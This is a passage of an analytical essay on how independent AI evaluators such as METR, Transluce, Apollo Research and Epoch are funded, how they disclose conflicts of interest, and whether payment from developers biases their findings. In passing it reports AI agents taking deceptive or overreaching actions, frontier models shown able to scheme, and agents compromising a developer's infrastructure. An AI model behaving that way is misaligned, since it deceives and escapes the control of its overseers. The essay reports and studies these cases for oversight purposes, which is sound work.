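Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most, which is a sensible hedge. But the investment gives Epoch a small stake in the success of an industry it measures, and the page does not name the stocks or give their value. Transluce holds no equity in developers or other assets directly tied to their value.

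### What AEF-1 requires

Epoch wrote its new disclosure rules after a public dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is meant to give evaluators a common set of rules in advance. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published the standard on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. So an evaluator with a lot of staff donations had a leading part in writing the rules on conflicts of interest, although Transluce's own policy is stricter than those rules in some places.

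AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for a particular evaluation. Much of the document is not about money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what AEF-1 treats as necessary for a credible evaluation. Evaluators need at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its inner workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented.

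Three provisions in its second part deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the system under test did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations and to implement it.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist asks about particular kinds, such as shares and second jobs.

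Section 2.3 applies most broadly because it covers how an organization works between reports. Once a policy is public, outsiders can compare it with what the evaluator does, and much of the criticism of METR and Transluce relies on documents they published themselves. But meeting the requirement doesn't show that a policy is good enough, because evaluators with very different policies can all meet it. METR refuses company money and uses a "reasonable person" test for staff conflicts. Transluce, whose policy cites requirement 2.3, has fixed recusal rules and would accept company money. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others.

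### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of the standard

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and published his second essay on December 3, 2026, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes and ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. By his count, nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. He notes that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the subject in about a page.

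In the second half of Bak-Coleman's cartoon about the AI company with a generous father, one of the two founders, Andy, gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. He worries about losing the offer and future evaluations, so he writes a favorable report. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

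Section 2.4's general rule covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, which plainly includes a job offer from the company under test. An honest Andy would have to disclose the offer. But under a general rule, a less honest Andy could decide that his sister's shares aren't relevant, whereas if asked about them directly, he would have to admit to them or lie. That is a good reason to add specific questions, even if the general rule already covers the same conflicts.

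Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist's employment question, to which METR could truthfully answer no despite its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The question also doesn't cover a job that ended last month or a finished consulting contract. The forum could cover these cases by asking about the previous few years and any current talks.

He also points out that section 2.2 bars control only by the developer whose system is being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control an evaluator that assesses the other. Section 2.4 would require disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator but would not forbid them. Medicine has a stricter precedent. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

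The standard's text does have this gap, but some of its supporters have already gone further. SecureBio doesn't let any AI developer control its research, including developers whose models it isn't testing. In a September 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators not be "owned or governed" by frontier AI companies, which would rule out control by a rival. It also asked that these evaluators have no other significant business with those companies. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire might still be allowed, depending on its size and terms.

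The third criticism is about family, friends and colleagues. The standard covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent, so it misses Andy's sister. This gap is harder to fix than the employment question, because people often don't know what their siblings own and may reasonably not want to ask. But they usually know where their siblings, housemates and close friends work, so a question about that would be easy to answer and would probably reveal the most important ties.

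The fourth problem is that an evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back, and a checklist could do little about it. Nearly every evaluator has this conflict, so disclosing it would do little to help readers distinguish between them. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the findings, would help more. The forum's letter goes partway by asking for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Adan and colleagues see a similar limit in AEF-1, which covers whether one evaluation met minimum conditions and assumes the evaluator already has enough access. They would also assess whether the evaluator can keep testing new models over the years without risking that access.

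Bak-Coleman objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The checklist has no question about this. The general rule in section 2.4 might cover it, but only if the evaluator knows what the donor owns and considers it relevant. To keep this workable, an evaluator could ask only its large donors, say those who supply more than a tenth of its revenue, whether they hold shares in a frontier developer, and publish the answers.

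### Four kinds of disclosure compared

The table compares what four organizations publish or have promised to publish. "Not stated" means the funding page, policy or statement of principles has no rule or figure on the point. METR and SecureBio have separate conflict of interest policies.

| Organization | Names of funders | Amounts or shares of revenue | Disclosure inside each report | In-kind support |
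|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes, above a minimum size | Amounts for almost all listed donations; none for developers | Promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access | Not stated |
| METR | Yes, but the list is incomplete | No | Yes, including unmitigated conflicts and redactions | Names the companies, but not the value |
| Transluce | Names the companies whose staff gave, but not the donors | Yearly share from developers and their staff | Yes, including money from competitors and their staff | Disclosed in research that uses it |
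| SecureBio | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, including when it received no funding | Not stated |

Each of the four organizations leaves out something another one publishes. Epoch gives the most detail about its donors, and Transluce is the only one to show how much of its income comes from the AI industry. METR and SecureBio disclose payment in the report itself, where readers are most likely to see it. Few people who read a news story about a model's test results will look up the evaluator's funding page.

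It is also useful that SecureBio says when it received no funding, because if a report doesn't mention money, readers can't tell whether there was none or the evaluator left it out. SecureBio also promises to keep a dated log of changes to its principles. A similar log from METR would show readers when it stopped accepting donations from lab employees.

Apollo Research and FAR.AI charge developers but disclose less about the money than one would expect. Apollo Research's four conflict rules do not require it to disclose fees. FAR.AI has promised to state on its policy page what share of its revenue comes from developers, but it has not yet done so. Readers of paid evaluations need these numbers more than readers of METR's work do.

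In-kind support gets the least attention. METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Disclosing the tokens is better than not mentioning them, but without a value readers can't tell whether they were worth $2,000 or $2 million. Developers publish prices for the models they sell, so METR could calculate what most of its free tokens would have cost and publish the total. Unreleased models have no public price, but METR could still report how many tokens it used on them.

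Organizations also have reason to report the terms of in-kind support, not just its value. Adan and colleagues, who mostly studied evaluation projects in Africa, count resources as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. By that test, philanthropic grants count in full, while computing credits from a provider count only in part. A $500,000 grant that has already arrived may therefore put less pressure on an evaluator than $500,000 of credits that a developer could cancel at any time.

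### When the funder hides its role

All of these rules bind the organization that receives the money, so they don't help much when a funder conceals its role from people who deal with that organization. For example, OpenAI funded a child-safety coalition, and outside groups endorsed the coalition's work without being told about the company's role.

The endorsers got no money, so they would have had nothing to report even under a perfect conflict of interest policy. But they lent the coalition their reputations and might have wanted to know that an AI company would benefit. FrontierMath's contributors were in much the same position. In both cases, someone asked people who cared about the cause for help without telling them a fact that could have changed their answer.

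An organization can partly protect itself by asking who is paying before it signs anything. A disclosure rule for funders would work better, since they always know when the money is theirs. Transluce's policy includes a limited rule of this kind, under which any developer that paid it for an evaluation would also have to disclose the payment. A developer could apply the same rule to every group it funds by publishing a single list of recipients, which outsiders could check against the recipients' own disclosures.

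### What readers can do with a disclosure

Disclosure of FrontierMath's funding did some good once it came. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, now states in its notes on the benchmark that OpenAI funded it and that OpenAI's models are among those tested, so readers who have never heard of the dispute can take that into account. Disclosure may also prevent some bad arrangements, because an evaluator that must publish a payment has to consider how it will look. It can also prompt an evaluator to take precautions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that disclosing conflicts makes possible bias easier to manage as well as easier to see.

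Disclosure works best when it points to something a reader can check or allow for. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after the company's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The table shows readers which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. It has limits, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide, but it is more useful than a general warning that the report is incomplete.

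A bare statement that an organization takes developer money doesn't tell readers how much to discount its findings. Disclosure can even make advice more biased. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. Those advisers gave more inflated advice when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from evaluating an AI model, and evaluators have reputations to protect, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

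Disclosure also does not reduce the developer's power over the evaluator. In the projects and joint tests that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access they needed had at most partial independence. The sample was small, and the finding follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval.

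## Whether the source of money changes what evaluators report

No study seems to have directly measured whether AI evaluators report different findings depending on who pays them. Readers can learn from a disclosure who paid an evaluator, but not whether the evaluator would have written something different for another funder. Researchers have mapped who funds evaluations, and some evaluators have been unusually frank about the pressures on them.

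### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders.

Developers ran 68% of the 519 mapped evaluations on their own models. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, little more than two per card. The same outsiders help evaluate models from different developers, and some get money from those developers.

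The researchers also tested whether the funding was more concentrated than chance would produce, since some overlap would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random. With ten funders and twenty evaluators, for instance, one funder might easily end up supporting four evaluators. The funding was concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and significantly more so than chance would explain.

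The study identified who funds evaluators but did not test whether those with developer funding reached milder conclusions than the rest. Concentrated funding also does not imply that the funders influenced anything. Few foundations are interested in testing AI models, so the same ones will appear repeatedly.

The map also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits any gift that neither side mentions. Developers write the system cards, so an outside test that a developer chose not to cite would also be missing. The 68% figure gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a quick benchmark run or a three-week investigation.

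Still, the argument about outside evaluators applies to only a minority of the evaluations in these cards. Most were done by the developer's own staff, who often own shares in the company that wanted to release the model. An outside evaluator is more independent than they are, even if the developer pays it.

There is some evidence that outside evaluators report different things than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' own reporting on matters such as bias and environmental costs with that of third parties. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Interviews also showed that developers gave low priority to some disclosures that only they could make, unless those helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement. This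 suggests an organization's incentives affect what it reports. But the study compares insiders with outsiders, and the difference between paid and unpaid outsiders could be much smaller.

### What METR publishes without company money

METR is the best available case for testing whether refusing developers' money changes what evaluators report, because it takes no money from developers but works closely with them. Its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that it still faced pressure, because it needed the companies' cooperation.

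That account also suggests that such pressure is likely to affect claims a careful author could reasonably keep or drop. METR stood by its main conclusions, so any effect was probably on the unflattering claims it left out. Readers can't discover these omissions by checking what the report says. METR could help by publishing how many claims it dropped, even without saying what they were.

The report still included many findings unfavorable to the companies. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality. But most of these findings described the four companies together, and criticism of a whole industry hurts each company less than criticism that names it. METR also wrote a private report for each participant, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, and the companies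 then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. The private reports may contain the sharpest comparisons.

METR has been blunter when reviewing a single company's work. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

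Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no." Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the research itself.

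METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. But by May it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion after criticizing its work, and had also agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment in its review of an earlier report on sabotage risk. A suspicious reader could say that METR gave Anthropic the answer it wanted, but agreeing with a correct conclusion isn't a sign of bias, and METR explained what had changed its mind. The harder cases will come when the evidence no longer supports a reassuring answer but the developer still wants one.

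The May review is also useful because METR published it in two versions. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the update covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix describes the differences, so readers can see how the review changed after the first draft, which is almost never possible with an evaluation.

With most reports, readers have to trust the evaluator's account of the editing. METR removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances from the report on its 2025 tests of GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight. His account of the redactions is probably true, but outsiders can't compare the tone of the redacted and unredacted versions.

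### Pressure through control of access

A developer that controls access can put pressure on an evaluator without paying or threatening it. The developer decides which models the evaluator sees, at what stage and for how long, and which questions are in scope. It can also offer worse terms for the next evaluation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, focusing on the week of July 7 to 13. The scope excluded the agents' earlier incidents in training, their later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

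METR took no payment for this work, though OpenAI covered tokens that METR valued at about $400,000. Neither fact explains the narrow scope, because only OpenAI had the records and it could have set the same limits for an evaluator it paid or one that bought its own tokens.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) criticized the limits in a September 9 letter to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the investigation disagreed about its value. One argued that nobody should call the report independent because METR's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient.

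OpenAI was more cooperative than it had to be, but the decision was still OpenAI's each time. A third commenter thought METR should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that the attack began outside the agreed dates. METR could have afforded to withdraw, which is one advantage of taking no fee. But the public would then have had only OpenAI's account of the incident, and a narrow outside investigation that states its limits seems better.

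METR listed the excluded subjects near the start of the report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for investigations that could trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months. So the narrow terms limited what METR could find but did not stop it from publicly asking for better ones.

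An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

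The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

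OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not discuss. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, including with outsiders it has invited in. But employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure what they are allowed to share, so the cautious ones will probably tell METR less, though nothing public shows that this has happened. Telling METR less would make its reports less informative even if the dismissals were justified and METR's own staff felt no pressure.

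### Harsh findings from evaluators that charge

Apollo Research's harsh reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are evidence that payment from developers does not reliably lead to mild findings, although Apollo may not have charged for both.

The o1 work also helped build Apollo's reputation. Apollo Research describes its 2024 findings as the first published evidence that frontier models can scheme, and *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review* covered them. An evaluator known for finding problems can attract researchers, donors and other clients, so it may gain as much from a harsh report as it loses. This incentive counters the fear that a client will hire someone else next time. It applies mostly to dramatic findings, because a report of common gaps in a developer's monitoring will annoy the client without attracting press coverage.

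Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also warned in Senate testimony, which Apollo wrote about on September 30, 2026, that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. The warning is unwelcome news for developers, but it is weaker evidence of independence than a harsh report on one client's model, because it applies to every company and may help sell Apollo's monitoring product.

Another possible sign of useful work is that a developer fixes what an evaluator finds. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, links evaluations of manipulation to a drop of more than 50 percentage points in how often Google's Gemini complied on the topics tested. The grant it describes pays FAR.AI to develop such evaluations for the EU's AI Office. A change that large is hard to explain if the test was a formality, regardless of who paid for it.

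The larger problem with judging paid evaluators by their publications is that some of their work is never published. Under its publishing norms, Apollo gives every new project the highest level of privacy by default, and staff have to argue for lowering it. Apollo has a good reason for this policy, since some of the research could be dangerous in the wrong hands. FAR.AI's non-disclosure agreements keep other work private. Outsiders can't tell how many of these unpublished projects produced findings that a client would have disliked.

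Suppose an evaluator completes 20 projects and publishes reports on 12, of which three, or 25%, are harsh. Across all 20 projects, the share of harsh reports could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the eight unpublished reports are harsh, to 55%, if all of them are. Readers therefore can't tell from the public record whether the evaluator is hard on its clients or mostly finds little wrong.

Outsiders also cannot count the unpublished work of METR, an unpaid evaluator. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to the work by codename. Paid and unpaid evaluators could both publish how many assessments they complete each year and how many remain private, which would reveal little about any client.

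### Why comparing METR with Apollo can't settle it

Medical researchers have compared hundreds of drug trials and found that company-sponsored ones more often favor the company's drug. Researchers could similarly compare how critical paid and unpaid evaluators of frontier AI are in their reports, but they couldn't isolate the effect of payment because there are far fewer evaluations and they differ in too many other ways.

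METR and Apollo test for different things, so a model might do badly with one and well with the other for reasons unrelated to fees. Results also depend on when the testing happens. Apollo's harshest finding about Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version, which Anthropic still had time to change. An evaluator that sees models early will find more faults than one that sees them a week before release, so a paid evaluator with earlier access could look more independent than an unpaid one.

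Developers also choose which evaluators to invite. A company might avoid a strict evaluator when it expects bad results and invite one only when it knows the model is safe. The strict evaluator would then publish mostly reassuring reports and look lenient in a simple comparison. Statistical adjustment can't do much about this, because the company's private expectations aren't in the data.

It is also unclear whether a harsher report is a better one. METR found the evidence Anthropic had supplied inadequate but still thought the conclusion was right. A study that scored METR only on whether it agreed with Anthropic, or only on the number of complaints, would miss part of METR's assessment.

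A simulation avoids some of these problems by changing the funding and holding everything else fixed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models a market in which the evaluator becomes a company that earns part of its income from fees paid by the developers it tests. Developers can submit several attempts and benefit from the best score. The simulation removes the usual reporting delay to show the mechanism at its strongest.

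When the simulated participants followed fixed rules, the market became slightly more concentrated, by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a change that large could easily have arisen by chance. When language models made the decisions, the market became less concentrated, though that result rests on only two runs. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while devoting slightly less to safety. These results concern how a market might develop, and they can't show whether a real evaluator would use milder wording for a client.

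### An experiment that could isolate the effect of money

A better study would randomly assign who pays the evaluators. An experiment on pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, is a good precedent. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013, a randomly selected group of plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard.

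The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the risk of an AI agent going rogue. But the experiment shows that researchers can test the question and that the effect can be very large.

For AI, the study could recruit evaluators willing to work under either of two arrangements. In one, the developer pays and decides whether to hire the evaluator again. In the other, a separate fund pays the same fee and assigns the next job at random. For each new model, the study would randomly assign some evaluators to each arrangement and give all of them the same access, time and computing budget.

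*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a separately governed fund that would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. The fund would not see their findings, because that could threaten its impartiality.

Before starting, each evaluator would register its tests, the results that would count as a serious problem, and a fixed scale of words for its conclusions. If "probably" and "plausibly" were separate points on that scale, a change from one to the other would be noticeable. Evaluators would also deposit a sealed draft before the developer saw anything. Researchers could later compare it with the published version and ask readers to rate both without telling them who had paid. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests what else to record, including who the evaluators were, what access they had and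 how others reviewed the work.

The study would also need a way to check the evaluators' accuracy. A separate team could train test versions of a model with known faults, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and see which evaluators reported them. Otherwise the researchers might learn which group was harsher but not which was more accurate.

The researchers could separate the effect of money from the effect of access by guaranteeing half of the evaluators in each funding arrangement two years of access, whatever they reported. The other half would keep their access only as long as the developer allowed it, as they do now. If guaranteed access made reports more critical but the source of money made no difference, METR's ban on company money would be addressing the smaller problem.

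The main practical obstacle is the small number of evaluators. Suppose those paid by the fund reported 80% of the planted faults and those paid by developers reported 60%. The study would need about 80 opportunities to catch a fault under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum took part and each tested two models under each arrangement, with four faults in each model, there would be 96 opportunities per arrangement. Because results from the same evaluator tend to resemble each other, the study would probably need more than 96. Splitting the groups again by access would require more still.

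Some evaluators couldn't join the paid group (METR's own rules would exclude it), so the results would apply best to organizations already comfortable with company money. People who know they are in an experiment may also behave unusually well. The study would have to run for several rounds, with real contracts at stake, because the temptation to please a client comes mostly from wanting to be hired again.

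Developers would have to agree to all this, or a regulator would have to require it. Until then, evaluators could save a dated copy of each draft before the developer reviews it and publish the changes afterwards, at least where no confidential information is involved. METR's two versions of its May review already come close to this.

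## How each policy affects an organization's income

An evaluator can refuse company money only if someone else will pay its staff. METR has found enough donors to refuse it. In the six months before August 14, 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates*. Smaller or newer organizations may find it harder to refuse.

### METR's income from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, METR announced about $38 million in funding for Canary, its joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*). METR's tax filing for that year shows revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million (summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). Donations and grants made up 99.7% of the revenue, and METR earned nothing from selling services.

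The Audacious funding exceeded METR's total revenue for 2024, so at least $3 million of it must have counted toward another year. Funders often announce a total for several years, whereas a tax filing covers only one. The $71 million is also a total of commitments. If it covers three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year, nearly three times what it spent in 2024. If it covers five, METR will receive about $14 million a year.

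METR raised this money before Dario Amodei named it in September as a possible embedded evaluator. But it was already getting more attention, because the *New York Times* had profiled it in April and its Frontier Risk Report had come out in May.

METR's updates page lists eight reviews or tests of a particular company's models, reports or monitoring systems between March and November 2026. At a hypothetical fee of $300,000 each, METR gave up roughly $2.4 million by not charging. That is about 10% of $24 million, which METR can probably do without, but it is 29% of everything METR spent in 2024. Refusing fees therefore costs an evaluator most, relative to its budget, when it is small, and METR's success in 2026 doesn't show that a new evaluator could also manage without them.

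### Competing with developers' salaries

METR's 2024 filing helps explain why Barnes thought fundraising was limiting its hiring. About half of METR's spending went to pay, and nobody listed in the filing received more than about $275,000, even counting benefits and pay from a related organization. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no nonprofit could match. Most of the people METR wants would cost far less.

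METR ended 2024 with a surplus of $5.4 million, but this is consistent with Barnes's complaint, because METR could spend the surplus only once and would have to pay higher salaries every year. Paying 30 researchers an extra $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, more than the whole surplus. METR could afford that if it had $24 million a year.

AVERI's budget gives another estimate of staff costs. Kahn reported that its $13 million goal was meant to cover 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including other operating costs. At that rate, $71 million would support about 50 people for three years. METR's website lists more than two dozen technical staff, so the new money should allow it to hire more people, unless pay at frontier developers keeps rising as fast as it has.

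### Figures for other organizations

FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and support at least 20 fellows annually. Developers' fees have contributed little to this growth, since all of FAR.AI's earned income made up 1.8% of its revenue in 2024.

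Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A grant that large saves a lot of fundraising, but Redwood would have trouble replacing Coefficient Giving as a funder.

The table separates annual revenue from other kinds of figures, which are not comparable with it or always with each other.

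| Organization | Amount | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Annual revenue |
| METR | About $17 million | October 2024 | Commitment through the Audacious Project |
| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments |
| FAR.AI | $24.3 million | 2024 | Annual revenue |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | 2025 | Commitments from several funders |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | November 2025 | One grant |
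| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | One grant |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | By January 2026 | Money raised toward a two-year budget |

Apollo Research is harder to assess because its 2026 funding announcement gave no amount. In 2024, when it already had some contracts with developers, its reserves averaged nine months of spending. METR's net assets at the end of that year covered about eight months, so charging developers had apparently not made Apollo much more financially secure than METR. Investment may have changed that since, but investors, unlike donors, will eventually want a return.

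These figures are no evidence that organizations must take developers' money to grow. But they cover only organizations that succeeded in raising money, so the table would omit an evaluator that refused company fees and then closed for lack of donors.

### If Transluce lost its staff donations

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 38% of Transluce's 2025 revenue. If they stopped giving, Transluce would keep 62% of that revenue and would have to increase its other income by about 61% (38 ÷ 62) to make up the loss.

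| Donations that stop | Revenue left | Growth needed in other income |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' | 94% | 6% |
| Anthropic employees' | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 62% | 61% |

If Transluce had revenue of $10 million, for example, it would lose $3.8 million and have to raise its other income from $6.2 million to $10 million. A reserve worth six months of spending would cover the gap for about 16 months. That might be enough time to find new donors if Anthropic's staff were the only donors to lose interest in Transluce. Finding them would be much harder if other donors were cutting back too.

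Transluce could also try to earn the money. It reported on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to build this into a sustainable business. If that share also held for 2025, earned revenue alone would have to nearly triple, from 20% to 58% of the previous total funding, to replace the staff donations. Some of the likely customers are developers, since Transluce's software for analyzing agents' behavior already has users at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transluce could therefore end up replacing gifts from developers' employees with payments from the developers themselves.

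Refusing donations from AI company employees can cost an organization more than refusing fees from the companies. If employees provided the same share of its revenue as they did of Transluce's, an organization with $10 million from other sources would have had another $6.1 million. METR's ban on employee donations may therefore cost it more than any of its other rules, though nobody knows how much those employees would have given.

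### The projected $40 billion a year

The ban could soon cost much more. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that at the 10% annual rate Ransohoff assumed, donors would give away roughly $40 billion a year. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than 10% of all US philanthropy.

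The projection depends on both listings going ahead at roughly the expected prices, and on donors giving quickly. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the donor consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that donors will give at rates closer to "the floor than the ceiling." US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year, less than half of Berger's figure. Employees also usually have to wait several months after a listing to sell their shares.

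Most of the money from tech IPOs would go to causes other than AI safety. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) also mentions bed nets, eye surgery and shrimp welfare. But evaluators are so small that even a tiny share would transform their budgets. One percent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its record six months.

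Some donors are already acting on the forecast. Transformer describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, that if a cause will receive a lot of money next year, a dollar given now is worth more to it than a dollar given then. This reasoning is sound if the money arrives, but if it doesn't, charities may have expanded on early gifts that donors can't repeat.

### How a fall in AI valuations would spread

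Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," meaning its budget rises and falls with the companies' share prices. This problem is separate from the conflict of interest that arises when funders own those shares, because even a funder with no wish to influence anyone has less to give after its investments collapse.

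If a frontier developer's shares fell, grants from foundations that hold them would probably fall by less at first. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, three quarters of it in Anthropic stock, and gives away 10% a year. If the stock halves in value, the foundation's assets fall to $6.25 billion and its annual giving falls from $1 billion to $625 million. But if it had already promised $400 million for that year, the amount left for new grants would drop from $600 million to $225 million, or by more than 60%. An evaluator whose grant was up for renewal could therefore lose all of it, even if those with signed commitments saw little change.

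Coefficient Giving still got roughly four fifths of the money it directed in 2025 from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It directed over $1 billion that year (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of it came from other donors. New donors with Anthropic wealth would reduce Coefficient's dependence on the couple but not on Anthropic's share price.

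If a developer's share price fell, donations from its staff could fall faster. An engineer with $20 million in stock who wants to keep $15 million for their family can give $5 million. If the stock halves to $10 million, they may give nothing. Developers would also want to save money, so they might cut voluntary testing and free tokens, but they would still have to pay for legally required audits. Apollo would find it harder to raise another round of investment.

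Together these losses could be severe. In an invented example, staff donations fall by 75%, foundation grants by 40% and earned income by 25%. An organization that gets 38% of its revenue from staff donations, 20% from earned income and the rest from foundations would lose about half its revenue. One that takes only donations, two-thirds from foundations and a third from unaffected sources, would lose about 27%. Income that seems to come from three separate sources may therefore depend on a single one.

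AI share prices might also fall just when governments and the public most wanted an outside investigation, because investors might sell if an AI agent caused a disaster.

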